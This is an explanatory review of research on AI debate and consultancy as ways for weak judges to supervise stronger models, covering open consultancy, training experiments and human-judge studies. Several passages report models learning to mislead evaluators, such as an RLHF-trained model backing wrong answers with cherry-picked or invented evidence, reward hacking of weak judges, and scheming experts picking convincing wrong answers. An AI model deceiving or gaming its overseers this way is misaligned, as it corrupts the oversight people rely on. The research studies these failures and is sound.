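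In a debate, the judge picks the argument with the higher score. The correct argument scores 2 points higher on average, but the difference has a standard deviation of about 14 points, so the correct argument wins only 56% of the time. An open consultant can't predict how the judge will react to a given argument either. But averaging over 1,000 arguments for each side reduces the noise in the difference from 14 points to less than half a point, so over many training questions the consultant should learn that true answers score higher and argue for the truth every time.

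The table shows the same model's results for smaller amounts of noise, assuming that the judge in an assigned consultancy accepts any argument that scores above zero.

| Standard deviation of the noise | Assigned consultancy | Debate | Open consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 54% | 56% | 100% |
| 2 | 69% | 76% | 100% |
| 1 | 84% | 92% | 100% |

The last column depends heavily on the expert being unable to predict the noise. Some of what looks like noise may be the judge's habits, such as reliably overrating a vivid quotation whichever answer it supports. An expert that could predict the judge's every reaction would choose whichever side was going to score higher, and its accuracy would fall to that of debate.

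An expert that can predict even a small part of the judge's noise will choose the correct side less often. If the noise has a standard deviation of 10 and the expert can predict a component with a standard deviation of 2, which is 4% of the variance, it would choose correctly only 76% of the time. Training on a judge's reactions can teach the expert that judge's habits, so the advantage of open consultancy could shrink as training continues.

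In another of Roger's models, the judge reads only Spanish and the expert doesn't know this. If a tenth of the quotations are in Spanish, the judge of a debate is right about that tenth and about half of the rest, for an accuracy of 55%. An open consultant would always defend the truth, in case the judge understands the quotation. This result also depends on the expert's ignorance, because an expert that worked out which language its judge could read would have nothing to lose by lying about texts in any other language.

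Roger put a probability of 0.7 on open consultancy beating both assigned consultancy and debate on QuALITY if researchers trained the expert with reinforcement learning. He gave 0.5 for GPQA's very hard science questions, with an expert that reasons before choosing. His evidence came from Khan and colleagues, whose consultants were more convincing when arguing for the correct answer than for the wrong one, even after selection for persuasiveness.

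That selection had narrowed the gap in win rates, but Roger expected the gap to grow in log odds, which he considers the natural scale for rewards. For example, if the win rate rises from 97% to 99% with correct answers and from 80% to 90% with wrong ones, the gap shrinks from 17 points to 9 but grows from 2.1 to 2.4 in log odds.

### Objections from Michael and Khan

In a reply to *Open consultancy*, Michael wrote that choosing a side isn't specific to consultancy. If developers trained a system on debate, the reward for winning would also shape its choice of answer. The system would put forward the answer it expected to convince the judge and debate it against the answer next most likely to win. It could also reason before choosing. Open consultancy should therefore be compared with open debate. Michael defended the even odds in the published experiments only as a way to measure supervision.

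Roger accepted the point about rewards. He also saw a use for assigned consultancy as a "debugging baseline" in papers about making debate work, but he thought a paper about using untrusted experts should compare debate with its best alternative.

He doubted that debaters could benefit as much from reasoning first. A model could generate chains of reasoning until one reached its assigned answer, but this might be a terrible way to argue for a wrong answer. Debaters would often have to add a separate justification. He suspected that for some tasks an open consultant's reasoning would be so much more informative than the debaters' speeches that it would be odd to call the result "debate".

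Roger had already suggested two ways of combining the methods. In the first, the judge of a debate also sees an open consultant's reasoning. In the second, "distilled debate", developers train an expert to predict who would win a debate and use its prediction as the answer. Distilled debate keeps the benefit of rebuttals and averages out noise in the judge's decisions, but people can no longer follow how the decision came about.

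Khan, the first author of the 2024 study of persuasive models, disputed the premise that an argument is equally convincing under every protocol. He could write a plausible argument that the square root of 3 is rational and another that it is irrational, and a judge who heard only one might accept either. In a debate, the judge has to choose between them, so more confidence in one answer means less in the other. In a consultancy, T and F need not add up to 100%, and he saw no reason to assume that T is greater than F when the consultant has no opponent. He also objected that Roger's noise model leaves out the comparison of arguments, which is the point of debate.

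If the wrong answer is more convincing, open consultancy does worse than assigned consultancy, because training rewards the expert for choosing the wrong answer every time, whereas random assignment puts it on the correct side half the time. Equally convincing answers are also dangerous, because a scheming expert loses nothing by choosing the wrong one. Roger acknowledged the problem in his post, but argued that anyone who knew the judge was this unreliable on a question should toss a coin instead of consulting an AI system.

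Open consultancy can produce lower judge accuracy than assigned consultancy even when the truth is more convincing on average. In an invented example with 100 questions, T is 90% and F is 30% on 60 of them. On the other 40, T is 85% and F is 90%, so both cases convince the judge. In assigned consultancy, the judge is right on all of the 60 and half of the 40, for an accuracy of 80%. A fully trained open consultant picks the correct answer on the 60 and the wrong one on the 40, so the judge's accuracy is 60%.

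Over all 100 questions, T averages 88% and F averages 54%. This large gap doesn't establish Roger's premise, because the argument requires the truth to be more convincing on each question. The acceptance rates in earlier experiments are also averages, so they show only that honest consultants usually convince judges more often than dishonest ones.

Roger agreed that open consultancy would probably work less well than debate with very capable AI systems, because how one argument counters another often matters. He considered it an empirical question when this starts to matter and for which tasks. He also conceded that the post might overstate open consultancy's advantage over assigned consultancy, and later changed "always" more effective to "usually".

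He still thought that supervisors should be able to identify questions on which the judge can't tell a good case from a bad one. In the example, they could ask for a case on each side and set aside the 40 questions where both cases convinced the judge. Khan considered open consultancy a better baseline for AI control than for scalable oversight, where the main problem is the judge's lack of expertise. AI control studies how to use models safely even if they are scheming.

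### Choosing sides by filtering finished sessions

Kenton and colleagues tested open consultancy without training the expert or running new sessions. They already had two consultancies for each question, and they kept the one in which the expert, Gemini Pro 1.5, had defended the answer it gave when asked directly. Its choices were therefore as accurate as its direct answers: 88% on hidden-article tasks, 84% on closed tasks and 71% on images.

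The open debate experiments reused the transcripts from ordinary debate and labelled the debater on the model's preferred side the protagonist. Judge accuracy is therefore practically the same in both. The label only makes it possible to measure how often the judge follows the model's choice.

The first published results contained a selection error, which was discovered after a comment from Roger. He noticed that weak judges listening to an open consultant on closed tasks were only about as accurate as when they answered alone. The judges would have done better by always agreeing with Gemini Pro 1.5, and he thought they might be too suspicious of it.

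When the researchers checked their code, they found that it had selected sessions using the judge's own direct answer instead of the consultant's. The stronger model had therefore defended each weak judge's own answer, and a judge that agreed would be only as accurate as when it answered directly. With the correct sessions, weak judges were roughly as accurate as the consultant answering directly. The researchers then replaced the plots.

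In the corrected results, judges sided with the open consultant at least as often as with the protagonist of an open debate. On hidden-article tasks, they were more accurate with the consultant. On closed questions and images, the strongest judge was about equally accurate in both formats, while weaker judges were more accurate with the consultant. Debate's lead over consultants who were equally likely to be assigned the right or wrong answer therefore disappeared or reversed when the consultant argued for its own answer.

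Judges believed an open consultant about as readily when it was wrong as when it was right, so their accuracy was high when it chose the correct answer and low when it didn't. Compared with open consultancy, judges in open debate were somewhat less accurate when the protagonist chose correctly but much more accurate when it chose wrongly.

Some invented figures show the same pattern. Suppose the expert is right on 84 of 100 questions. In a consultancy, the judge accepts 80 of the 84 correct answers and 15 of the 16 wrong ones, for 81 correct verdicts. In a debate, the judge accepts 72 of the correct answers and 10 of the wrong ones, for 78 correct verdicts. Accuracy is higher in consultancy, but the judge catches six of the expert's mistakes in debate and only one in consultancy. As a training signal, this consultancy would reward 95% of correct choices and 94% of wrong ones, so the expert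 would gain almost nothing by being right.

Kenton and colleagues consider a judge's ability to catch the stronger model's mistakes perhaps the most important one for training. They found that when consultants argued for correct answers, judges were about equally accurate with open consultants, who choose their own side, and assigned ones. When consultants argued for wrong answers, judges were less accurate with open consultants. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the questions Gemini Pro 1.5 gets wrong are harder than average, whereas random assignment produces wrong answers to easy and hard questions alike. Because the expert's correct and wrong choices concern different questions, these results don't directly measure its incentive to be honest. Measuring that requires comparing both sides of the same question.

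Roger was not surprised that judges missed a mistaken consultant's errors, because he sees open consultancy as a way to extract a model's beliefs, not to correct them. He wanted to know whether an expert trained to be convincing would keep arguing for what it believed. The filtered sessions can't show this, because the filter puts the consultant on the side it believes.

He proposed training a consultant to be as convincing as possible, letting it choose its side, and checking whether it learns to defend answers it thinks are wrong. A stricter test would add a small reward for choosing badly, to distinguish a strong pull towards honesty from luck.

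### Later experiments with choice or training

No later experiment seems to have tested Roger's prediction as he stated it. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* includes consultancy, but the prompt assigns the consultant a position. Carro and colleagues still assigned sides in 2026. Recchia and colleagues agree that training would make open consultancy a stronger baseline, but say that even the untrained version is hard to beat reliably.

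The closest test that involved training came from outside the debate literature. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied whether ordinary training on human approval makes a model's mistakes harder to notice. Their model received a QuALITY question with two answers, picked one and argued for it. They started with a small Llama 2 model, which they had trained to imitate the answers and arguments from the 2023 study by Michael and colleagues.

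They then trained the model to win approval from a reward model. In one version, the reward model had learned from human judgements collected by Khan and colleagues, and in the other from the preferences of chatbot users. 35 human evaluators judged the model's answers to a sample of 250 questions from before and after this training. They had three minutes for each answer and could read the passage. The last row of the table covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

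| | Reward from judgements of QuALITY arguments | Reward from chatbot preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in human approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points |
| Evaluators' error rate, before and after | 42.9% to 58.5% | 40.8% to 48.2% |
| Wrong answers that evaluators accepted, before and after | 41.0% to 65.1% | 46.7% to 70.2% |

Approval rose, but the model's answers were hardly more accurate. It learned to support wrong answers with cherry-picked or invented evidence and subtle reasoning errors. In Roger's scheme the expert's choice is the final answer, so a reward has failed if it makes the expert's choices more convincing but not more accurate.

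The study is evidence against assuming that any reward for persuasion will produce honesty, but it doesn't settle Roger's prediction. Wen and colleagues trained their model on an imitation of human judgement. The model could exploit this imitation in ways that might not work on the judge itself. A small model may also often be unable to tell which answer is correct, while Roger's argument is about an expert that knows more than the judge. The study also didn't compare the trained model with assigned consultancy or debate.

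*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* let four language models choose which side to defend, without training them. The researchers already knew the models' opinions on the paper's 145 subjective questions, most of them moral dilemmas. Before each consultancy, and before debates in which the experts spoke in turn, the researchers described a judge likely to hold the opposite opinion and asked the model which side it preferred to defend. The models tended to choose the judge's side over their own.

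The actual judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, had instructions to be objective and did not play the character described. The models were more persuasive when they defended their own opinions, so trying to please the judge may have made them less persuasive. Subjective questions have no answer key, so the experiment does not measure accuracy. But it does show that an expert told to persuade may choose a side based on what it believes about the judge, even when that belief is wrong.

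### The agent score difference

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues, who reject judge accuracy as a measure, think results for open consultancy depend too much on the honesty of current models. They illustrate this with a protocol called OpenTrust, in which the expert chooses an answer and the judge always believes it. When they let Claude 3.5 Sonnet choose a side on a sample of school mathematics problems, it chose the correct one more than 90% of the time. OpenTrust would therefore have high accuracy even though nobody is supervising the model.

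Their alternative is the agent score difference between arguing for the correct answer and arguing for the wrong one. Using the judge's confidence T and F from above, the logarithmic version is

D = ln(T) − ln(F)

With T at 80% and F at 60%, D is about 0.29. Under OpenTrust, the judge is fully convinced either way, so D is zero. Calculating D requires one run for each side of a question but doesn't require assuming which side the expert would choose. D is positive exactly when T is greater than F, which is Roger's condition for an open consultant to choose the truth.

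They also model an expert that favours the better-paid side without always choosing it. It argues for the correct answer with probability

e^(D/β) / (1 + e^(D/β))

where β determines how strongly rewards influence the choice. As β approaches zero, the expert always chooses the side that earns more, like Roger's fully trained consultant. When β is very large, it chooses almost at random, as in assigned consultancy.

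Their scores for the 100 mathematics problems used squared errors instead of logarithms and averaged about 1.4 for debate and 0.3 for interactive consultancy. With β set to 1, as in the paper, these averages correspond to an expert that argues for the truth about 80% of the time in debates and 57% to 59% in consultancies.

The single argument without questions is the protocol closest to Roger's proposal. Honesty was rewarded far more there than in the interactive consultancies, as his reasoning requires. But on these problems, it was rewarded no more on average than with the judge alone, where the expert is rewarded most for agreeing with what the judge already believes.

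The researchers also checked whether honesty became more advantageous as experts got better at earning high scores. It did in debates and in the single-argument protocol, but they found no significant trend in interactive consultancies. They compared only five versions of the expert, counting versions with and without a calculator separately, so this is weak evidence about how the methods would work with much stronger models.

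For yes-or-no verdicts at even odds, the difference is a − b and carries the same information as accuracy, so a difference of 0.5 always means 75% accuracy. With graded scores, the two measures can disagree. Suppose a trusting judge has T at 95% and F at 55%, and a cautious judge has T at 55% and F at 45%. The trusting judge accepts both answers and is right half of the time, while the cautious judge is always right. Yet D is 0.55 for the trusting judge and 0.20 for the cautious one. Someone who needs a verdict should prefer the cautious judge, but someone who uses the judge's confidence as a reward may prefer the trusting one, because honesty raises the expert's reward by more under that judge.

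In simultaneous debates between identical debaters, the judge reads the same transcript whichever side counts as the expert's, so F is 1 − T and D depends only on the judge's confidence in the correct answer. In consultancy, T and F come from separate conversations, so a judge can be highly confident in the correct answer after one and in the wrong answer after the other.

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues acknowledge that the agent score difference still depends on models that can imitate honest and dishonest experts when told to. They also suggest that future work examine the worst cases as well as the average. In the earlier example with 100 questions, D averages 0.64, a good score, even though a fully trained open consultant would choose the wrong answer on 40 of them.

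## Separating the second argument from the rebuttal (2024 to 2026)

A debate adds to a consultancy both a case for the other answer and a chance for each expert to reply. When judges do better with debate, the gain could come from either, and comparing debate with consultancy doesn't show which. This matters in practice because it is easy to ask a language model for one argument for each answer and show the judge both. If judges do as well with those arguments as with a debate, refutation, the mechanism that Irving and colleagues relied on in 2018, isn't helping them.

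In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (September 2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael tested two stronger forms of consultancy that they designed to separate these effects. They called the original form single consultancy.

### Three kinds of consultancy

In this version of single consultancy, the consultant makes two speeches for its assigned answer and the judge asks no questions. The judge has nothing to compare the case with, so the prompt instructs it to treat the answer as probably wrong if an honest consultant would have had better arguments than the ones given.

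Ensembled consultancy, which averages the scores from two single consultancies, corrects for a judge whose scores are consistently too high or too low. For example, a judge who agrees too readily overrates both answers, and the two errors largely cancel. Averaging also helps a judge who is usually unsure but recognises a conclusive argument, because one confident score then decides the result.

Double consultancy shows the judge both cases together. The judge can weigh one quotation against another, which corrects errors that averaging leaves in place, such as being impressed by a passage that fits both answers. Unlike debaters, the consultants can't see or reply to each other's speeches. Since that is the only difference, comparing double consultancy with debate should show what replies add.

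To see how the formats differ, suppose the question is why a ship's captain went ashore, and the correct answer is that he needed medicine. One consultant quotes the captain asking for a doctor's address. The other has to argue that he was deserting, and quotes him complaining about his crew.

| Format | What the judge reads | Probability given to the correct answer | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | The honest consultant | 75% | Right |
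| Single consultancy | The dishonest consultant | 30% | Wrong |
| Ensembled consultancy | Each consultant separately | 52.5% | Right |
| Double consultancy | Both consultants together | 65% | Right |
| Debate | Both experts, with replies | 85% | Right |

Single consultancy produces one right and one wrong verdict, an accuracy of 50% on this question. Averaging gives the right answer, but only narrowly. If the dishonest consultant had persuaded the judge to 80% confidence instead of 70%, the average confidence in the correct answer would have been 47.5% and ensembled consultancy would have failed. A judge who sees both quotations together could still get it right, since a man can complain about his crew and also need medicine, while a deserter has little use for a doctor's address. In a debate, the honest expert could add that the complaint dates from an earlier voyage, which a consultant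 who has never seen the other side's quotation has no reason to mention.

### Training experts to win

Khan and colleagues had made their experts more persuasive by selecting among a model's arguments, whereas Arnesen and colleagues trained the model itself. They started with a version of Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, whose context window could fit a whole QuALITY story. They first trained it to imitate speeches from the 2023 human experiments and from Khan and colleagues' GPT-4-Turbo experts, producing one debater and one consultant.

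They then trained both with a modified form of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which takes two texts written for the same purpose and makes the model more likely to write the better one. To produce these pairs, the model wrote two versions of its first speech, then two versions of its second speech after each of those. The judge read the four resulting transcripts and gave its confidence in the answer the model was defending. Each second speech was scored by the judge's confidence after reading its transcript, and each first speech by the average confidence across the two transcripts that contained it.

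Ordinary DPO uses only the information that one speech beat the other. The modified version also takes account of how much better it was, by training towards a target preference for the first speech of

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−γ(C₁ − C₂)))

where C₁ and C₂ are the scores of the two speeches and γ determines how much a difference counts. In debates γ was 7, so scores of 70% and 60% gave a target of 67%. Each of the two rounds of training added 7,512 pairs of speeches, from 1,252 questions. The experts earned their reward by convincing the judge, whether or not their answer was correct.

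The consultant learned to win single consultancies, and the same model wrote the speeches for the ensembled and double versions. Nobody trained a consultant to win when the judge sees both sides, since that would be a one-speech debate.

The judge was GPT-4-Turbo, which could not see the stories. Without further training, it agreed with consultants 72% of the time, even before they had learned to persuade it. Arnesen and colleagues wanted a tougher baseline, so they fine-tuned the judge on human verdicts from about 1,600 debates and consultancies. After that, it sided with the initial consultant only 36% of the time.

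### Where debate's nine-point lead comes from

The test used 433 questions from QuALITY's HARD subset. The table gives judge accuracy averaged over experts saved at different points in training. A question counts as easier if, before DPO, the debater chose the correct answer when allowed to pick its side. It did so 66% of the time.

| Format | All questions | Easier questions | Harder questions | Effect of DPO on accuracy |
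|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | 68% | 73.5% | 56.7% | No significant trend |
| Ensembled consultancy | 72% | 79.2% | 59.3% | No significant trend |
| Double consultancy | 75% | 82.2% | 62.0% | No significant trend |
| Debate | 77% | 82.5% | 65.7% | Up 4 points (p < 10⁻⁶) |

Debate leads single consultancy by nine points, and double consultancy closes seven points of that gap. Four of the seven come from having a score for each side, and three from reading the sides together. Someone who compared debate only with single consultancy could credit all nine points to the contest between the debaters. Recchia and colleagues, who later showed people arguments for both answers in a similar arrangement, also single out double consultancy as the strongest of these baselines.

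Debate's remaining two-point lead over double consultancy comes mostly from the harder questions, where it is 3.7 points ahead, compared with 0.3 points on the easier ones. This lead is an average over training and probably understates the final gap, because debates became more accurate during training and double consultancies did not.

Training raised the consultants' win rate from 36% to about 50%, but judges of single consultancies became no more accurate. At even odds, this means that both acceptance rates, a and b, rose by about 14 points, so training made the consultants more convincing by roughly the same amount whether they were right or wrong.

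The result from Arnesen and colleagues is better evidence about training without an opponent than the decline Khan and colleagues saw. Khan and colleagues' strongest consultants won more than 90% of the time, which alone keeps accuracy below 60% when consultants are equally likely to be assigned the right or wrong answer. Arnesen and colleagues' trained consultants won only half of their sessions, so accuracy had plenty of room to rise.

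Rebuttals do not seem to explain debate's remaining lead. Arnesen and colleagues trained another set of experts to make only one speech each, and judges were as accurate in these debates as in two-speech ones. In both one-speech debate and double consultancy, the judge reads two independently written arguments, so the formats differ only in how the experts were trained. At the start of training, judges were equally accurate in both. In the second half of training, they were more accurate with every version of the debater than with any version of the consultant, and the difference was significant against all but the last consultant.

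An opponent therefore seems to help during training even when the two sides cannot reply to each other. After DPO, the debater quoted 96% more words from the story than before, while the consultant quoted 70% fewer, although that drop was barely significant. In the consultant's second speech, 98% of the quoted material repeated the first. A model trained against an opponent may learn to use evidence because an unsupported claim that looks convincing on its own looks weak next to a case with evidence.

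The consultant may also have learned the quirks of one judge. Arnesen and colleagues had GPT-4o, which had no training as a judge, assess the same debaters and consultants. Its win rates correlated with the original judge's at 0.98 for the debaters but only 0.51 for the consultants.

The replies added nothing, perhaps because the judge ignored them or because they were poor. One published transcript suggests they were poor. In a debate about why a family is travelling, both experts begin their second speech by claiming that the opponent has misinterpreted a character's words, which could be said in almost any debate about a story. The debaters were also much smaller models than the judge, and knew more only because they had the text. More capable debaters might refute better.

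### What changed from the group's first attempt

Earlier in 2024, the same group ran a preliminary experiment with less encouraging results. It used only one-speech debates, with sixteen experts made by combining four models with four levels of best-of-N sampling. Judges were more accurate with more skilled debaters, as the theory predicts. But accuracy rose with skill almost identically in double consultancy, and the two formats did not differ significantly overall (p = 0.38). Debate beat ensembled consultancy (p < 0.01).

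The group suspected that debate would show its value in longer exchanges or with more capable models. The later experiment added a second speech, but the one-speech results suggest that this was not the important change. A better explanation is what made some experts more skilled than others. In the first experiment, skill differed mostly because of the underlying model, the speeches it had imitated and the number of arguments sampled, and only one of the four models had gone through DPO. A more capable model writes better arguments in any format, so a link between skill and accuracy is not evidence that debate itself works. In the later experiment, all the experts started from the same small model and differed in how long they had trained and for which format.

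### A critic who can agree

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, May 2026) compared one-sided and two-sided formats on tasks with no hidden text. The tasks were 976 competitive programming problems from CodeContests+ and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver has to infer a rule from example grids and produce the missing grid exactly. A stronger model, the proposer, wrote a solution, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct.

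The proposer always defends its own solution, so the baseline is open consultancy. The proposing models solve 60% to 74% of these tasks when asked directly, well above the 50% chance that a randomly assigned side is correct. The second expert, the critic, also has no assigned side and decides whether to agree after reading the solution. The two experts can therefore take the same side, which is impossible in a debate between opposing answers.

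Because uneven odds reward a judge for accepting everything, the researchers used macro-F1, which gives equal weight to spotting correct and incorrect solutions. For correct solutions,

F1 = 2A / (2A + B + C)

where A is the number of correct solutions the judge accepts, B the number of wrong ones it accepts and C the number of correct ones it rejects. The same formula with the roles reversed gives the F1 for incorrect solutions, and macro-F1 is the average of the two. If 70 of 100 solutions are correct and the judge accepts all 100, accuracy is 70% but macro-F1 is only 0.41. A judge who accepts 60 of the 70 and rejects 20 of the other 30 has an accuracy of 80% and a macro-F1 of 0.76.

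The experiment had four formats:

- Opening-only consultancy: the judge sees the problem and the solution.
- Consultancy: the proposer also defends the solution in two speeches.
- Opening-only debate: the judge sees the solution and the critic's first assessment of it.
- Debate: the proposer and the critic also argue for two rounds.

Comparing the two opening-only formats shows what the critic's first assessment adds. Comparing debate with consultancy shows what the critic adds in total when the proposer also defends its solution. The table's last column shows how often the judge reached the same verdict with and without the two rounds of argument.

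| Proposer and critic / judge | Task | Gain from the critic's opening | Gain of debate over consultancy | Same verdict without the two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +0.185 | +0.140 | 96.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +0.177 | +0.140 | 99.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 / Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +0.140 | +0.157 | 94.1% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Programming | −0.016 | +0.014 | 93.6% |
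| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Programming | +0.023 | −0.002 | 86.6% |

Debate clearly helped in the first three pairs, and the critic's opening was enough to produce the gain. In the last pair, the argument changed many verdicts without improving them. The judge switched 104 solutions from reject to accept and 28 from accept to reject.

The improvement came mainly from judges accepting fewer wrong solutions. In the three successful pairs, the share of sessions in which the judge accepted a wrong solution was 7 to 10 percentage points lower in debate than in consultancy. On the puzzles, the proposer's own defence helped judges recognise correct solutions they would otherwise have rejected, but it also led them to accept more wrong ones.

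Elasky and colleagues attribute the split between the pairs to two conditions. The critic has to be better at spotting correct solutions than a judge who sees only the solution, and the judge has to check what the critic says. In the gpt-oss pair, the critic had no such advantage. The judge also did its own checking in 82% of its correct verdicts in consultancies but only 31% in debates, according to a review by Claude Opus that no person has verified. In one session, the critic correctly pointed out that a program failed when its input was zero. The judge replied that the program treated zero as a special case, but the code didn't do that.

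This explanation is still a hypothesis because it rests on only five pairs. In the successful pairs, judges also ended up within three points of the critic's own score. They benefited from a critic who was free to agree with good solutions, and they might do worse with one assigned to attack those solutions.

### How a stronger judge shrinks the gain

The researchers tested how much the result depended on the judge by having Qwen3.5-122B, which had already served as proposer and critic, judge the same programming transcripts. They also tried a simpler prompt. The original prompt told judges to distrust the proposer's defence and to find a specific failing input before rejecting a solution, and some judges had responded by inventing bugs. The table gives macro-F1 scores.

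| Format | 35B judge, original prompt | 35B judge, simpler prompt | 122B judge, original prompt | 122B judge, simpler prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening-only consultancy | 0.661 | 0.746 | 0.801 | 0.788 |
| Consultancy | 0.692 | 0.774 | 0.805 | 0.820 |
| Opening-only debate | 0.846 | 0.847 | 0.847 | 0.846 |
| Debate | 0.833 | 0.847 | 0.837 | 0.839 |

With the stronger judge and the original prompt, the gain from the critic's opening fell from 0.185 to 0.046, and debate's lead over consultancy fell from 0.140 to 0.033. Both differences remained significant. Debate scores barely moved, so nearly all of the change came from better judging of one-sided material. Changing the prompt had a similar effect on the weaker judge and roughly halved debate's lead, to 0.073. With the stronger judge and the changed prompt together, the lead was 0.019 and no longer significant (p = 0.121), although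 the critic's opening still added 0.057.

Part of the original lead therefore came from a prompt that made consultancy look worse than necessary. But the simpler prompt lowered the gpt-oss judge's scores in all four formats, so it is not always better.

A judge can also be too weak to benefit from debate. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal extend the experiments to mathematics in *When does debate help a weak judge?* and say that debate beats consultancy only once the judge is above a certain level of capability. Together, the results suggest that a critic helps most when the judge can check an objection but would not have thought of it.

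The quality of the answer key also matters. In February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako reported that debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions, and that showing the judge only the answers worked at least as well as either. One of their test sets was BigCodeBench, a collection of programming tasks, and they blamed its faulty tests for many of the judge's apparent errors on it. When a test is faulty, a critic can truthfully say that correct code will fail it. Automated checks later found problems in 646 of BigCodeBench's 1,140 tasks.

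### When a reply matters

In both projects, letting the experts argue for longer made no measurable difference to the judge's accuracy, but the projects differ in when refutation begins. Arnesen and colleagues had each expert write an opening speech without seeing the other's, so neither could refute the other until the second speech. In the 2026 experiments, the critic reads the solution first, so its opening is already a reply. The 2026 results show that the proposer's answer to the critic and the exchange that follows add little, but they don't show that a judge can do without refutation.

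Elasky and colleagues also tested adding a second expert who does not reply to the first. In this setup, which they too call double consultancy, two consultants independently write and defend their own solutions to a programming problem, and the judge assesses each solution. With the larger Qwen models, macro-F1 was 0.717 with two consultants and 0.695 with one (p = 0.24). With the smaller models, it was lower with two consultants (0.638) than with one (0.694, p = 0.003). On reading questions, by contrast, adding a second argument whose writer had not seen the first had closed most of the gap between consultancy and debate.

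The tasks probably explain the difference. A question about a story comes with two answers, and any good argument for one is also an argument against the other. A program can fail in many ways, and seeing a second program doesn't show the judge where the first one is wrong. The two consultants may also make the same mistake, since neither has to disagree with the other. An expert who has read the first program can point to the faulty line. So a direct reply probably matters more when the answer is a long piece of work than when the judge picks between two short options.

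It may also matter more with skilled experts, such as the university debaters in Michael and colleagues' 2023 study. But that study ran only single consultancy, so nobody knows how much smaller its ten-point gap would have been if judges had read two independent arguments.

Training could make replies useful again with a weak judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash class on mathematics problems, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. When the judge saw only the solutions, the model gradually learned to write wrong ones that the judge accepted. Adding a critic kept the judge reliable for much longer and raised the model's peak accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7%, compared with 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers. They had to limit the length of the critiques because, in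 early trials, the critic wrote longer and longer ones and won almost every time.

With an even weaker judge, the model learned to exploit the judge's errors sooner, but letting the model answer the critic offset this. Elasky and colleagues measured only single verdicts, and no model was being trained to fool their judges, so their finding that one critique is enough may not hold during training.

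## People who already hold a view, or trust the adviser (2025 to 2026)

Judges in most of these experiments had no prior opinion about the answer, because the questions were about fictional stories they hadn't read. Judges in the 2023 study also knew that a consultant was equally likely to defend the right or the wrong answer. By contrast, an ordinary user who asks a chatbot about vaccines or tax law often has a view already, and has good reason to think the chatbot is usually correct.

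Two studies from 2025 each restored one of these conditions. The first recruited people with strong opinions, but its consultant was still equally likely to argue for the right or the wrong answer. The second asked people questions they knew little about and gave them an adviser they knew to be mostly correct.

### Judges recruited for their beliefs

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* recruited 650 people in the United States through Prolific, an online marketplace for research participants, surveyed them about COVID-19, and kept 68 as judges. Half of the judges held mainstream views, and the rest were sceptics who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks didn't work.

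The judges assessed 121 claims from the Check-COVID dataset, whose makers had compared each claim with scientific articles. GPT-4o screened the dataset for claims that would sound plausible whether true or false, and where people's beliefs might affect their judgment. The researchers then made the final selection by hand. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical masks. Another was that men often have higher levels of antibodies than women after exposure to the virus.

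A person's general outlook is a poor predictor of whether they will be right about claims this specific. Someone who distrusts all masks may correctly agree that cloth masks are worse than surgical ones. Before their sessions, mainstream judges were right about 64% of the time and sceptics about 61%. The experiment is therefore better evidence about people who have already committed to an answer than about people whose general beliefs lead them to wrong answers.

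GPT-4o played all the experts. The researchers gave it web pages to cite, with reliable sources for the true version of each claim and misinformation for the false version. Judges couldn't open these pages. A consultant arguing for the wrong answer could therefore cite real publications. In the story experiments, a dishonest expert could only quote passages from a text that supported the other answer.

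In each session, the judge marked the claim true or false and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. They did both again after three rounds in which they could question the experts. The researchers collected 448 debates and 448 consultancies on COVID-19 claims. The table gives judge accuracy before and after these rounds.

| Judges | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% to 70.1% | 61.4% to 60.0% |
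| Mainstream | 64.2% to 71.1% | 63.4% to 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% to 69.0% | 59.3% to 64.3% |

Judges were ten points more accurate after debate than after consultancy (p < 0.01). The paper's abstract describes the benefit for mainstream judges as "+15.2% accuracy", but this is the gap between their final accuracies in the two formats. Debate raised their accuracy by 6.9 points, almost exactly as much as it raised the sceptics', and consultancy lowered it, which accounts for the rest of the gap. Among sceptics, the 4.7-point gap between the formats could easily be due to chance (p = 0.2).

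The order of the sessions probably helped debate. All 68 judges did consultancies first, and the researchers then chose 51 of them for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges therefore had more practice and may have been better at weighing arguments. They knew hardly more about the claims at the start, but their first guesses might not reflect that skill, and the design does not separate its effect from that of the format.

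### When the consultant agreed or disagreed

Judges' overall accuracy barely changed in the consultancies, although many judges switched answers. The published percentages imply that judges went from a wrong answer to a right one in 79 sessions and from a right answer to a wrong one in 85. The next table shows how often judges ended up right, broken down by the judge's first answer and the consultant's assigned answer.

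| Judge's first answer | Consultant's answer | Sessions | All judges | Mainstream | Sceptical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 135 | 89.6% | 91.2% | 88.1% |
| Right | Wrong | 140 | 49.3% | 39.5% | 60.9% |
| Wrong | Right | 83 | 74.7% | 77.5% | 72.1% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 90 | 18.9% | 9.3% | 27.7% |

The researchers conclude that agreement with the consultant often reinforced judges' beliefs and that disagreement frequently triggered resistance. The figures support the first conclusion better than the second. Judges gave up their first answer in about 60% of sessions when the consultant disagreed with them, compared with 14% when it agreed. They apparently did not hold their opinions on these claims very firmly, at least against a fluent opponent with citations.

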